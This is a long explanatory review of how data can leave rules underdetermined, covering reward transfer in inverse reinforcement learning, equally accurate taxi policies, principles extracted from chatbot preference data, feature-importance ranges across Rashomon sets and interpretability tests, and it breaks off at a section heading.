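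A reward that fits the original demonstrations may fail when the dynamics change, because its shaping terms cancel out only under the original dynamics. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the reward transfers to all slightly different dynamics and all constraint limits only if the observer can identify it up to an added constant. The constant is harmless because it changes the reward of every action by the same amount.

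One way to identify the reward this precisely is to restrict the possible rewards in advance. The researchers tested this in a grid with 36 cells, where the expert earned 0.5 in each of two cells and had to limit its time in two restricted areas. One set of candidate rewards had an adjustable value for each of the 20 cells on the edge, which was restrictive enough to meet their condition for exact identification. The other had a value for all 36 cells and did not meet it. The table gives the loss in the expert's objective, which combines average reward with a bonus for random behaviour:

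| Method | Loss with the original limits | Loss without limits |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints known, 20 values | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Constraints known, 36 values | almost 0 | 0.0017 |
| Constraints ignored, 20 values | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Constraints ignored, 36 values | 0.010 | 0.59 |

The method that ignored the constraints and used 36 values did fairly well when the original constraints applied but worst when they were removed. Good performance under the original constraints therefore did not reliably show that the reward would transfer. These results assume complete knowledge of the expert's behaviour, so more demonstrations would not have helped.

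Another way to identify the reward is to observe experts in environments with different dynamics. Two environments can be enough in theory, but *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that they must differ substantially when data are limited. In the paper's counterexample, the expert's actions have almost no effect on what happens in either environment. The opposite of the true reward then explains the behaviour almost perfectly, but leads to very poor results in a third environment where actions matter. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward learned in two sufficiently different environments transfers to any other, and that one learned in a single environment can still transfer if the dynamics change only slightly.

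Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a program that chooses the dynamics under which the expert gives the next demonstration. It first tries each available option, then picks the one that should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. The program needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that someone can easily change the dynamics, for example by varying the friction in a robotics lab.

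### Policies that behave identically until the task changes

Transfer can also fail when several learned policies fit the original task equally well. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) studied this in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, using a simulated taxi that had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They computed an optimal policy, recorded its action in every state, and trained 100 neural networks to imitate it, varying only the random seed.

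The researchers then used a model checker, a program that works out every possible course of events, to compare the networks exactly. Of the 100 networks, 82 behaved identically and always completed the five jobs, but they differed in how strongly their outputs responded to each input. For example, fuel ranked second in importance for some and third for others. The paper lists 21 networks that shared a full ranking with at least one other, so the remaining 61 apparently each had a unique ranking.

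Next, the researchers increased the number of jobs for five of these networks. The table gives the probability of completing all the jobs:

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 or 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Network 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% | 0% |
| Network 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Network 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% | 0% |
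| Network 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of the five | 100% | 87.5% | 42.3% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Majority vote | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The model checker had proved that the networks would act alike in every situation that could arise during five jobs, but a sixth job created new situations. The study does not establish that the different importance rankings caused the different results, or that anyone could have used the rankings to predict which network would do best.

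A majority vote among the five networks worked well for up to seven jobs but always failed for eight, where a randomly chosen network would have succeeded 4.6% of the time. Gross and colleagues' conclusion that the vote outperforms a randomly chosen network therefore does not hold for eight jobs. Network 2 did at least as well as the vote throughout, although nothing in its behaviour on the original task distinguished it from the others.

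The researchers also considered a "permissive" policy that allows any action chosen by at least one of the five networks. With the right choice among these actions, the taxi could complete all ten jobs every time. The model checker found this best case using a full model of the new task, and a taxi without such a model would have no way to choose the right network to follow. The permissive policy does make it easier to search for a good policy, because it cut the states to check from 72,064 to 6,209.

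The taxi results are a recent example of underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found it in medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Their retrained models did equally well on ordinary tests but differed on "stress tests", which included unfamiliar data, specific groups of people and deliberately modified inputs. The taxi study went further by proving that its networks behaved identically on the original task, yet they still diverged on the longer one.

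D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural mismatch between training and use. A structural mismatch should give identically trained models the same defect, whereas underspecification makes their behaviour vary. A constraint learned from a car with weak brakes has a structural problem, because even perfectly trained models would all set too large a clearance for a car with strong brakes. Retraining a model several times and comparing the results can reveal the taxi's problem but not the car's. Detecting the car's problem would require demonstrations from a car with different brakes, or a separate model of how each car moves.

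## Do principles extracted from recorded choices state the rules behind them?

Principles that a language model extracts from recorded choices can predict some further choices, but they rarely state the rule that produced those choices. Formal candidates, such as a rule set or a map of forbidden cells, give a definite answer in every case they cover. A principle such as "prefer the more helpful answer" leaves its reader to decide what counts as helpful and what to do when another principle favours the other answer. Lists of quite different principles can also fit the same record about equally well.

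### Inverse Constitutional AI

Developers train chatbots partly on preference data. Each entry contains a prompt, two answers and a mark showing which answer a person or a model preferred, but not the reason. In Constitutional AI, a training method that the company Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write a list of principles, or constitution, and a model judges answers by it. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed this process. Their method (ICAI) looks for a list c of at most n principles that lets a language model M reproduce as many recorded choices as possible:

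maximize agreement(p₀, p_M(c)) subject to |c| ≤ n

Here p₀ stands for the recorded choices and p_M(c) for the model's choices when it judges by c. The method has five steps:

1. A language model reads a pair of answers with the preferred one marked, and proposes principles that would explain the choice.
2. The program groups similar principles together.
3. It keeps one principle at random from each group.
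4. A model applies each remaining principle to every pair and reports which answer it favours, or that it is not relevant.
5. The program discards principles that don't help to reproduce the choices or that apply to too few pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n.

In the first test, the researchers planted three arbitrary preferences in 30 pairs: cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon over raspberry ice cream. With a list of extracted principles, GPT-3.5-Turbo reproduced 87% of the choices on average, compared with 38% without one. The lists often closely matched the planted preferences, although the test used the same 30 pairs that the lists were extracted from.

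The next test used human choices from AlpacaEval, a collection of answers to instructions. The researchers extracted principles from 65 pairs of answers and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o matched 68% of the choices with a list of the extracted principles and 73% without one, so the list added nothing to the preferences the model already had. When the researchers reversed every recorded choice, the list raised GPT-4o's agreement from 27% to 66%. GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 39% with the same lists.

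Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that a successful constitution is rarely unique, citing Breiman's Rashomon effect. They also state that their method cannot show whether the people who made the choices used the extracted principles.

### Why a list is not yet a decision rule

Suppose users of the coding assistant compare pairs of answers to questions about deleting files:

| Pair | Shorter answer | Answer that warns about data loss | Preferred answer |
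|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | neither | first |
| 2 | equal length | second | second |
| 3 | first | second | not recorded |

A program extracts "prefer the shorter answer" and "prefer the answer that warns about data loss" from the first two pairs. Each principle is correct whenever it applies, but they conflict on the third pair, and the list doesn't rank them. A user who cares most about brevity and a user who cares most about safety would both have made the first two choices.

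A majority vote can't settle a conflict between two principles, because each answer gets one vote. Giving priority to the more accurate principle doesn't work either, because both are perfectly accurate on the recorded choices. A language model asked to judge by the list of principles will choose an answer, but it has to supply the order of priority that the list lacks.

Rewording the list can also change the result. Adding "prefer the answer without unnecessary words" hardly changes the list's meaning, but it would probably give the shorter answer a two-to-one majority. Redundant rules don't change the result of a rule set, because one applicable rule is enough to flag a case.

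Longer lists leave far more open. Suppose that each of d principles favours one answer in every pair, that a unanimous vote is decisive, and that swapping the two answers swaps the decision. The number of decision rules that meet these conditions is

2^(2^(d−1) − 1)

This gives 2 rules for two principles, 8 for three and 32,768 for five.

### How much depends on who applies the list

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much this gap matters in practice. They separate three roles:

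- The *discoverer* proposes principles.
- The *annotator* decides which answer each principle favours, or that the principle does not apply.
- The *executor* combines the principles into a final choice.

The researchers used three data sets: AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena (choices by users of a public website for comparing chatbots) and PRISM (conversations that often involve social or ethical questions). They ran the method on each data set with six language models. For each of the 18 combinations, the program chose 30 principles that together gave the most accurate majority vote on the training data.

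The table gives average results on new pairs, where guessing would be 50% accurate. ICAI+ is a refined version of the method.

| Executor | Accuracy, ICAI | Accuracy, ICAI+ | Agreement with model judge, ICAI | Agreement with model judge, ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Most accurate applicable principle | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
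| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |
| Collection of trees | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |

The margins of error are about 2 to 3 points for accuracy and 4 to 6 points for agreement. With the original principles, the model judge and the majority vote disagreed on more than a quarter of the pairs. Given their accuracies, this implies that both were right on only about 49% of pairs. Much of a list's apparent success in explaining the choices therefore depends on the executor.

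Single decision trees may have done worst because they need a very large number of leaves to represent majority votes. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) leaves to reproduce a majority vote among an odd number d of principles. For 29 principles, that is at least 16,384 leaves, whereas a fixed order of priority needs only 59.

The annotating models also disagreed at times. Two different models agreed 82.8% of the time on whether a principle applied. When both found that it did, they agreed 72.2% of the time on which answer it favoured. (The paper's summary gives 73%, which is its detailed figure for ICAI+.) When the same model repeated the task, it agreed with itself 87.0% of the time on the first question and 80.5% on the second.

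A model's vote differed from its own earlier vote 19.5% of the time and from another model's vote 27.8% of the time. Changing the model therefore added only about eight percentage points to the instability, most of which was already present within a single model. Clifford and colleagues nevertheless attribute a substantial part of the disagreement to real differences in how models interpret the text.

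### Different lists with similar accuracy

In an appendix, Clifford and colleagues compare two lists of principles extracted from the PRISM data, one by DeepSeek v3.1 and the other by GPT-4o-mini. Each model then judged new pairs by its own list, and their accuracies were almost equal, at 65.7% and 66.0%.

The two lists were very different in content. DeepSeek's list favours answers that show understanding of the user's concern, pay attention to relationships and fully embody a character's traits. GPT-4o-mini's list favours answers that invite the user to say more, avoid repeating books the user has read and give practical advice on managing cash flow. Reading only one list would give a misleading impression of how firmly the data support it.

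The researchers selected these two lists because their accuracies matched, so the comparison doesn't show how common such pairs are. The match also depends on how the lists are applied. In the paper's full results, a majority vote was 65.2% accurate with DeepSeek's principles and 60.8% with GPT-4o-mini's. The model judge may have made up for weaknesses in GPT-4o-mini's list. A judge with no list would have been a useful comparison, since GPT-4o did better without one in the original AlpacaEval test.

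### What refinement improves

Many principles from the original method applied to only a few pairs. In one AlpacaEval run, the median principle applied to about two of the 520 training pairs and was right both times, but the median accuracy on new pairs was about 60%. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, found a principle about engaging with the user's interest in a particular hot sauce.

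ICAI+ tries to remove or repair such principles before they reach the list. It tests each candidate on up to 100 recorded pairs and drops those that rarely apply or are often wrong. In most runs, the minimum accuracy was 55%. If a candidate's accuracy is between 55% and 65%, the discoverer rewrites the candidate using examples of where it succeeded and failed.

The new versions often contain exceptions. One favours specific details "except when the prompt requests brevity". An exception such as "prefer the shorter answer unless it omits a warning about data loss" would settle the conflict in the third pair of the example. But the first two pairs support the opposite exception equally well, so refinement can settle this conflict only if the record includes a choice between brevity and a warning.

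With ICAI+, the majority vote became almost as accurate as the model judge. (The paper's abstract gives their accuracies as 66% and 67%, slightly higher than the detailed results.) The two also agreed more often, and both were right on about 54% of pairs, up from 49%. This is useful because anyone can check how a majority vote reached its result. The judge's accuracy rose by only one point, which is within the margin of error.

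Refinement hardly changed how consistently different models interpreted the principles. Agreement on the favoured answer rose from 72.2% to 73.0%, while agreement on whether a principle applied fell from 82.8% to 80.9%. Principles with more exceptions may be harder to apply, especially for the weakest of the six models. It is also unclear how to measure a single principle's quality, because one that is accurate on its own may only duplicate others in the list.

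### Tests against planted rules

Real preference data do not record the principles behind the choices, so Henneking and Beger built a dataset with known principles. They chose five from Anthropic's constitution, had GPT-4o rewrite harmful answers to follow one of them, and treated the rewritten answers as preferred. On 50 new pairs, the original method and two improved versions reproduced 92% to 94% of the choices.

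A language model then rated the extracted lists' similarity to the planted one from 1 to 10. The extracted lists scored 5.0 to 5.4, and an unrelated list scored 2.2. The planted list scored only 5.8 when compared with itself, so the ratings can show that a list is roughly on the right subject but not that it states the right principles.

On real data about harmful answers, the best extracted list reproduced about 61% of the choices. The unrelated list, which included a preference for cats over dogs, still reproduced 57%.

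*Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, October 2026) reported a stricter test. The researchers gave language models 100 or 200 labelled examples, each with seven or eight features. A hidden rule involving up to four of the features determined the labels. Depending on its form, the rule required all of its conditions to hold, at least one, or some minimum number. The researchers told the models which form applied and checked that the examples left only one possible rule.

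Four open models predicted the labels of new cases with 67% to 83% accuracy. When asked to state the rule, they gave one that was correct for all cases at most 6% of the time, and this rate was usually zero. On average, they named about seven features as relevant, nearly all of the features present. Applying the stated rules gave only 50% to 63% accuracy and reversed about a third or more of the models' correct predictions. The rule a model stated was therefore usually not the one behind its predictions.

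These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and training can largely remove the failure. Liu and colleagues trained a smaller model both to state rules and to predict labels, after which it stated 97% of new rules correctly and predicted labels with 98% accuracy. A version trained only to state rules got 96% of them right but predicted labels no better than chance, so a model can state the correct rule without using it.

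Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, tested less formal criteria, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. One model labels texts by a written criterion. A second model sees the labelled texts and tries to reconstruct the criterion. The researchers then label new texts by both versions and compare the labels m and m′ using mutual information:

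I(m; m′) = Σ P(m, m′) log₂ [P(m, m′) / (P(m) P(m′))]

This measure is zero if the two sets of labels are unrelated, and reaches one bit if they always match and "yes" and "no" are equally common. As a benchmark, the researchers planted 40 rules that a program could check, such as whether a text contains a question mark.

Of 1,270 criteria, 321 reached the benchmark and 884 were still improving as the models became more capable. The other 65 levelled off below it, and many of these concerned identity or social groups, such as a community's in-jokes. Showing the second model 90 labelled texts instead of 30 did not help, and all 65 stayed below the benchmark even with the much stronger GPT-5.6.

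Even a high score would not prove that the second model had found the original criterion. Spangher and colleagues note that a simple substitute such as "longer than the median" can also carry over to new texts.

Some preferences may not fit into any list of written criteria. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* that written criteria can capture at least 85% of preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review.

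### Are loosely stated principles still useful?

A principle can reveal a problem in the data even if nobody followed it deliberately. Findeis and colleagues selected principles that looked like possible biases and tested each one separately on over 13,000 choices. A preference for numbered lists matched 73% of the choices it applied to in AlpacaEval, 72% in PRISM and 62% in Chatbot Arena. A preference for "overly lengthy" answers matched 57% to 58% in Chatbot Arena and PRISM, and applied to almost every pair.

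This is a good use of the method. A model trained on the data could learn to write longer answers whatever people's reasons were for choosing them, and testing principles separately avoids having to combine them. The results still depend on how one annotator, GPT-4o-mini, interpreted each principle. They also don't show that people preferred length itself, because longer answers may contain more information. Even if no bias appears in the list, the data may contain one that the discoverer did not propose.

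Explaining the motives of particular people is much riskier. The method extracted lists of principles from 30 PRISM choices by people born in one region, and the lists mostly favoured concise answers. The lists raised GPT-4o's agreement with those same choices from 58% to 77%. Many other explanations could have done as well, because there were so few choices and the lists were not tested on others. Findeis and colleagues warn that someone could pick whichever explanation supports a prejudice about a group.

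A reviewer who read a summary such as "usually refuses deletions" would know what to investigate, but not what the coding assistant does when the user confirms a deletion. Clifford and colleagues suggest using disagreements between executors or annotators to find such gaps, so people can examine the unstable cases and revise the principles before anyone trains a model on them.

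## Which explanations hold across equally accurate models?

An explanation that is true of one model is often false of another that is equally accurate. Explanations that hold for the whole Rashomon set tend to be weaker. They give a range for a feature's importance instead of one number, or leave some features unranked. If two features carry the same information, the data may show that the pair matters but not which one does.

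### Two claims about importance

"Deletion matters" can mean that a particular model uses this feature, or that the process behind the data uses it. Here, the process is the coding assistant, and the models are the rules that an analyst fits to its log. An analyst who chooses "refuse if B" can correctly say that this rule depends only on whether a command deletes something. The analyst cannot conclude the same about the assistant from the log, because "refuse if C" fits equally well and ignores deletion.

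Anyone with access to a model can find out which features it uses by changing its inputs. A claim that the process being modeled depends on a feature needs further evidence, such as experiments on the process or a finding that every good model depends on that feature. Even when all the good models agree, the claim can be wrong if none of them resembles the process.

### The range of importance across good models

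*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, by Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici, starts from permutation importance. This method shuffles a feature's values among the cases, so that they no longer carry any information about the outcome, and measures how much worse the model predicts. *Model reliance* expresses the result as a ratio:

MR(f) = (loss of f after shuffling) / (loss of f before shuffling)

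A model reliance (MR) of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature, and an MR of 2 means that shuffling the feature doubles the model's loss. *Model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest MR in the Rashomon set. If the highest MR is close to 1, an analyst can drop the feature with little loss of accuracy. If the lowest is well above 1, every model in the set relies on the feature.

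The ratio requires a model that makes some errors. Suppose that the earlier log of 100 commands has ten wrong entries: six permitted commands appear as refusals, and four refused deletions outside the project appear as allowed. The three one-rule candidates still tie for the best fit, each with an error rate of 10%. To shuffle B, the calculation combines each command's value of B with the other features and the outcome of every other command. This gives the following values of MR:

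| Rule | B shuffled | C shuffled | B and C shuffled together |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Refuse if B" | 4.9 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| "Refuse if C" | 1.0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| "Refuse if B and C" | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.9 |

Model class reliance therefore ranges from 1.0 to 4.9 for both B and C, but is exactly 4.9 for the pair. Every good rule relies heavily on the pair, although a good rule can omit either B or C.

These ranges depend on the tolerance. At zero tolerance, no good rule uses A, so A's range is 1.0. At a tolerance of 2%, the Rashomon set also includes "refuse if A and B", and A's range becomes 1.0 to 1.7.

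Another common test removes a feature and retrains the model. Here, both B and C would look unimportant because the retrained model could use either one in place of the other. Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version of model reliance, which shuffles a feature only among cases that match on the other features. B never varies among logged commands with the same C, so its conditional reliance is 1.0 under every rule. B does add no information beyond C, but a careless reader could conclude from this result that deletion is irrelevant.

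For linear models, the range may not even have an upper end. If the loss is the average squared error, the reliance of a model β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ on x₁ is

MR = 1 + (2 / loss) × [Cov(y, x₁)β₁ − β₂ Cov(x₂, x₁)β₁]

Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are always equal and have a variance of 1, and that the outcome y is their shared value plus noise with a variance of 0.5. All models whose weights add to 1 then make the same predictions, and the formula for reliance on x₁ reduces to 1 + 4β₁². Reliance is 1 when β₁ is 0, 5 when β₁ is 1, and 17 when β₁ is 2. The range is finite only if the analyst limits the size of the weights.

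In their main test, Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, the commercial program the data set is named after. Because the program is secret, they trained flexible regression models to reproduce its risk scores for violent reoffending, using the records of 3,373 defendants. They set the tolerance at about 10% of the loss. Model class reliance ranged from 1.00 to 1.56 for race and sex together, and from 1.77 to 3.61 for age, prior offences and whether the charge was a felony.

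Shuffling race and sex therefore raised no good model's loss by more than 56%, and some good models barely used them. The gap between the two ranges is uncertain, because they overlap once sampling error is included (1.00–1.73 and 1.62–3.96). Applying the result to COMPAS also requires assuming that at least one good model relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, directly or through unrecorded substitutes. Prior offences can act as a substitute for race, so low reliance on race does not establish that COMPAS treats racial groups alike.

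In simulations, the method stayed reliable when linear models approximated a moderately curved relationship, but failed when the curvature was stronger. More data generally made these failures worse, because it reduced the uncertainty around a biased estimate. Computing the range for neural networks remained an open problem.

### Allowing for a different sample

Model class reliance describes one data set, and a slightly different sample can give a very different range. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* by bootstrapping 124 simulated cases, drawing 500 new samples from them with replacement. The Rashomon set contained ten models in some samples and over 10,000 in others. For one feature, the range of importance was −0.1 to 0.33 in one sample and 0.33 to 0.36 in another. Importance here is a difference in loss, so zero means no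 reliance. A researcher would conclude from the first sample that the feature is dispensable, and from the second that every good model needs it.

Their method finds the Rashomon set for each bootstrap sample and calculates the feature's importance in every good model. It then averages the results into a distribution:

RID(k) = average over samples of the share of good models with importance at most k

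Each sample has equal weight, however many good models it produces.

Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on four simulated processes where they knew which features mattered. It separated all the relevant features from the irrelevant ones, as did four of the alternatives. In a harder test, they checked whether a range computed from one data set contained the true process's reliance on a feature in 500 new data sets. The method succeeded 95% of the time, while each alternative missed almost every time for at least one feature. Its ranges were also more stable. On noisy data, the median overlap between ranges from independent data sets was 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.55 for two methods that used the Rashomon set without resampling.

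Using good models to draw conclusions about the true process requires assuming that models with nearly the same loss as the process also have nearly the same feature importance. Interchangeable features violate this assumption. In the assistant's error-free log, B and C coincide in every bootstrap sample, so resampling cannot separate them. At zero tolerance, with a penalty for extra rules, two-thirds of the good rules mention B and two-thirds mention C. The method would therefore report a positive importance for each feature in 67% of good models. This percentage reflects how many candidate rules mention the feature, not the probability that the assistant uses it.

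A similar caution applies to the paper's case study, which looked for genes that help predict high levels of HIV activity in 14,614 infected cells from two donors. The little-studied gene LINC00486 had positive importance in 78.4% of good decision trees, averaged over 738 bootstrap samples. Donnelly and colleagues call this strong evidence that the gene is necessary for good models. But they also report that its range of importance included zero in 96.2% of the samples, which suggests that nearly every sample had some good trees that didn't rely on it. The result is better evidence that the gene deserves a laboratory study than that it is necessary. Most of the other genes had very low importance, which is useful to know because each such study costs tens of thousands of dollars per donor.

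The method needs a model class whose Rashomon set a program can compute. In 2023 these were mainly decision trees and linear models.

### Keeping only what all good models share

The methods above measure importance over a whole data set. A *feature attribution* instead explains a single prediction by giving each feature a positive or negative contribution. SHAP, a popular attribution method, starts from reference cases and replaces their feature values, one at a time, with those of the case being explained. A feature's contribution is the average change in the prediction when its value is replaced, over all possible orders.

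*Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) keeps a statement about attributions only if it holds for every good model. A statement can be about the sign of a feature's contribution or about which of two features matters more. The resulting ranking is a *partial order*, in which some pairs of features have no ranking.

In the paper's opening example, the first two of four features play symmetric roles in the true function. Four of five neural networks ranked the second feature above the first. The fifth, which was the second most accurate, ranked them the other way round. Averaging the networks would wrongly suggest that the second feature matters more. The consensus method leaves the two unranked but places both above the third feature, as all five networks do.

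Laberge and colleagues require unanimity because majority voting can produce a contradictory ranking. If three models rank three features as XYZ, YZX and ZXY, two of them place X above Y, two place Y above Z, and two place Z above X. However, under unanimity, one model in 1,000 with a different ranking can remove a statement.

One test compared two people from the COMPAS data. A 22-year-old Black man with no prior offences had a risk score of 6, and a 54-year-old white man with three prior offences had a score of 3. In the best-fitting model, race accounted for part of the gap. Among all the models within 2% of the lowest penalized loss, age always contributed most, but race's contribution was positive in some and negative in others. The gap can therefore be explained without race, but that explanation may not be correct, because these models used seven features and the real program uses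 137.

Another test predicted whether people earned over $50,000 a year, using random forests, which average many decision trees. The researchers trained 1,000 trees and considered every forest containing at least 798 of them. Any two such forests share at least 596 trees, so they are far from independent. The researchers call this collection a conservative approximation of the Rashomon set, but it is a subset, so agreement is easier to reach within it, and an equally accurate forest outside it could still disagree.

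For one woman with a low predicted income, gender contributed almost nothing in any of these forests. Laberge and colleagues suggest that a company could use such a result in court to argue that none of its models rely on gender. Their conclusion is weakened because the result covers only one prediction and one group of similar forests. The forests also used marital status and family relationship, which can carry information about gender.

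When features are interchangeable, a consensus explanation can leave out almost all of them. For an unconfirmed deletion, B contributes to the refusal under "refuse if B" but not under "refuse if C", so the method would drop B, and likewise C. In a test on house prices, the researchers avoided much of this problem by first removing one feature from each strongly correlated pair.

### Can explanations tell good models apart?

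One can also use explanations to find out how good models differ, rather than what they share. This works only if the explanations are accurate, and a "correct" explanation is rarely available to check them against.

Researchers often use a linear model's weights as the correct explanation. But many scores depend only on whether an explanation has the right features, signs or order. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out that an explanation gets the same score whether the weights are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98. The second feature hardly matters in the first model but matters almost as much as the first feature in the other.

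The researchers proposed an alternative called AXE, which scores an explanation by how well its top features predict the model's output:

1. Take the features that the explanation ranks highest for a case.
2. Find the recorded cases that are most similar on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the case from its outputs for these neighbours.
4. Repeat for all cases and report the share of correct predictions.

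In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (January 2026), Rawal, Delaney and colleagues tested the AXE metric on ten models built to hide discrimination from auditors. On realistic inputs, each model decided by race or gender alone. On the artificial inputs generated by SHAP or the similar method LIME, it used harmless "foil" features instead, so that the explanation would hide the discrimination. A good metric should score an explanation that names race or gender above one that names a foil.

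AXE scored the correct explanations higher than the false ones for all ten models. The correct explanations scored at least 95%, and the false ones scored 68% to 77%. Two older metrics, which change a feature's value and measure how much the output changes, were less reliable. One failed to rank the correct explanations higher for three of the models, and the other failed for seven.

None of the foils carried the same information as race or gender. If one had, it would have scored about as high, and AXE would have failed to distinguish the two. Suppose AXE evaluates explanations of "refuse if C" on the assistant's error-free log. An explanation based on C scores 100%, but so does one based on B, because B predicts every logged decision equally well. AXE can reject features that do not predict a model's output, but it cannot identify which of two interchangeable features the model uses.

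### Testing explanations against behaviour

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, June 2026) uses metamorphic testing, a software engineering technique for programs whose correct output nobody knows. The technique checks whether a program's outputs relate to one another as they should. For example, if an explanation ranks one feature above another, changing the first should change the prediction more than changing the second.

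The researchers trained 85 models of six types on each of two data sets and kept those whose squared error was within 15% of the best. This left 16 models for California house prices and 27 for wine quality, all based on decision trees. They then tested five relations on 50 cases per data set. The table gives the rate of violations:

| Expected relation | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
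|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top feature affects the prediction more than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Models with the same top feature respond to it in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| Models with different top features each respond more to their own | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few pairs |
| Features with almost no attributed importance have little effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
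| The top two features' effects are in proportion to their importance | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The third relation is the most relevant to the Rashomon effect. A pair of models passes only if each model responds more strongly to its own top feature than the other model does. If each half of this test were a coin toss, 75% of pairs would fail, which is close to the observed rates. So when SHAP or LIME ranked different features first for two models, the rankings revealed little about how the models differed. Spieker and colleagues conclude that such differences are often artefacts of the explanation method.

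The evidence for this is limited. The top feature differed between models in only 10% to 12% of comparisons with SHAP and at most 3% with LIME. The test also changes each feature by a fixed amount, which can produce unrealistic inputs. A decision tree's predictions change in steps, so a feature can decide the prediction for a case even though a small change to that feature has no effect.

Explanations can agree even when the models differ. LIME ranked the same feature first for the wine models in over 99% of comparisons, while SHAP showed differences in 12%. One feature may dominate, but Spieker and colleagues warn that LIME may instead be hiding real differences between the models.

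### Should explanations differ when mechanisms differ?

Rawal and colleagues argue that explanations should differ when two models reach the same predictions by different mechanisms. Spieker and colleagues evaluated two existing methods and found that most of the differences in explanation they tested did not match the models' behaviour. The two positions are compatible because Rawal and colleagues describe what good explanations should do, not how existing methods perform.

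Whether disagreement between explanations is a sign of unreliability depends on its source. In an example from Rawal and colleagues, four methods explained the same diabetes prediction by the same neural network. One ranked family history highest, another ranked blood glucose highest, and body mass index counted for the diagnosis in some explanations and against it in another. There was only one model, so the conflict must come from the methods. But "refuse if B" and "refuse if C" are different models and should receive different explanations, so a method that gave them the same one would hide a real difference. For a claim about the assistant itself, this difference is a warning that the log is not enough to determine which feature matters.

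Rawal and colleagues also propose that explanations should not depend on how a model treats unrealistic inputs, which raises a harder problem. They justify this principle with the deceptive models, whose behaviour on artificial inputs is irrelevant to real decisions. But "refuse if B" and "refuse if C" behave identically on every logged command. If only logged commands count as realistic, no test of their behaviour can show that their mechanisms differ. Permutation importance separates them only because shuffling creates commands missing from the log, such as confirmed deletions.

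The two principles can therefore conflict when features always coincide in the data. Someone who can read the rules can see the difference directly. A neural network has no written rules to read, and several circuits inside it may explain its output equally well. Submitting a confirmed deletion to each model would show which feature that model uses, but only a test on the assistant itself would provide new evidence about the assistant.

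## Can looking inside a system settle which rule it follows?

Looking inside a neural network can exclude many explanations of how it reaches its decisions, but it rarely leaves just one. In networks small enough for an exhaustive search, thousands of explanations have passed the usual tests. But many of these differ only in detail. Experiments that change a network's internal state can also distinguish between some rules that fit its recorded decisions equally well.

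### From behaviour to internal computation

The coding assistant's log doesn't show whether it refuses all deletions, all unconfirmed commands or only unconfirmed deletions. But if the assistant is a neural network, its developer can also read and change every number it computes to reach a decision. *Mechanistic interpretability* tries to explain behaviour through these internal computations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the hope that it will help researchers detect and control dangerous behaviour, but say that current methods may not be good enough for the failures that behavioural tests miss.

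A small logic problem illustrates the main methods. The function XOR ("exclusive or") is on when exactly one of two inputs, x and y, is on. Two ways to compute it are:

- Work out "x or y" and "not both", and require both to be true.
- Work out "x without y" and "y without x", and require either to be true.

The outputs always agree, so behaviour cannot show which method a network uses.

A *circuit* is a part of the network that can reproduce the behaviour on its own. In a *causal intervention*, researchers change an internal value during a run and observe the effect on the output.

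To test whether a network follows a particular algorithm, researchers pair each intermediate step of the algorithm with some of the network's neurons. They then perform an interchange intervention, copying those neurons' values from a run on one input into a run on another. Suppose a neuron seems to represent "x or y". Researchers record its value when both inputs are on, then insert that value into a run where both are off. If the neuron represents "x or y", the output should turn on. If it represents "x without y", the inserted value means "off" and the output should stay off. *Interchange accuracy* is the share of these interventions in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

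### An exhaustive search in small networks

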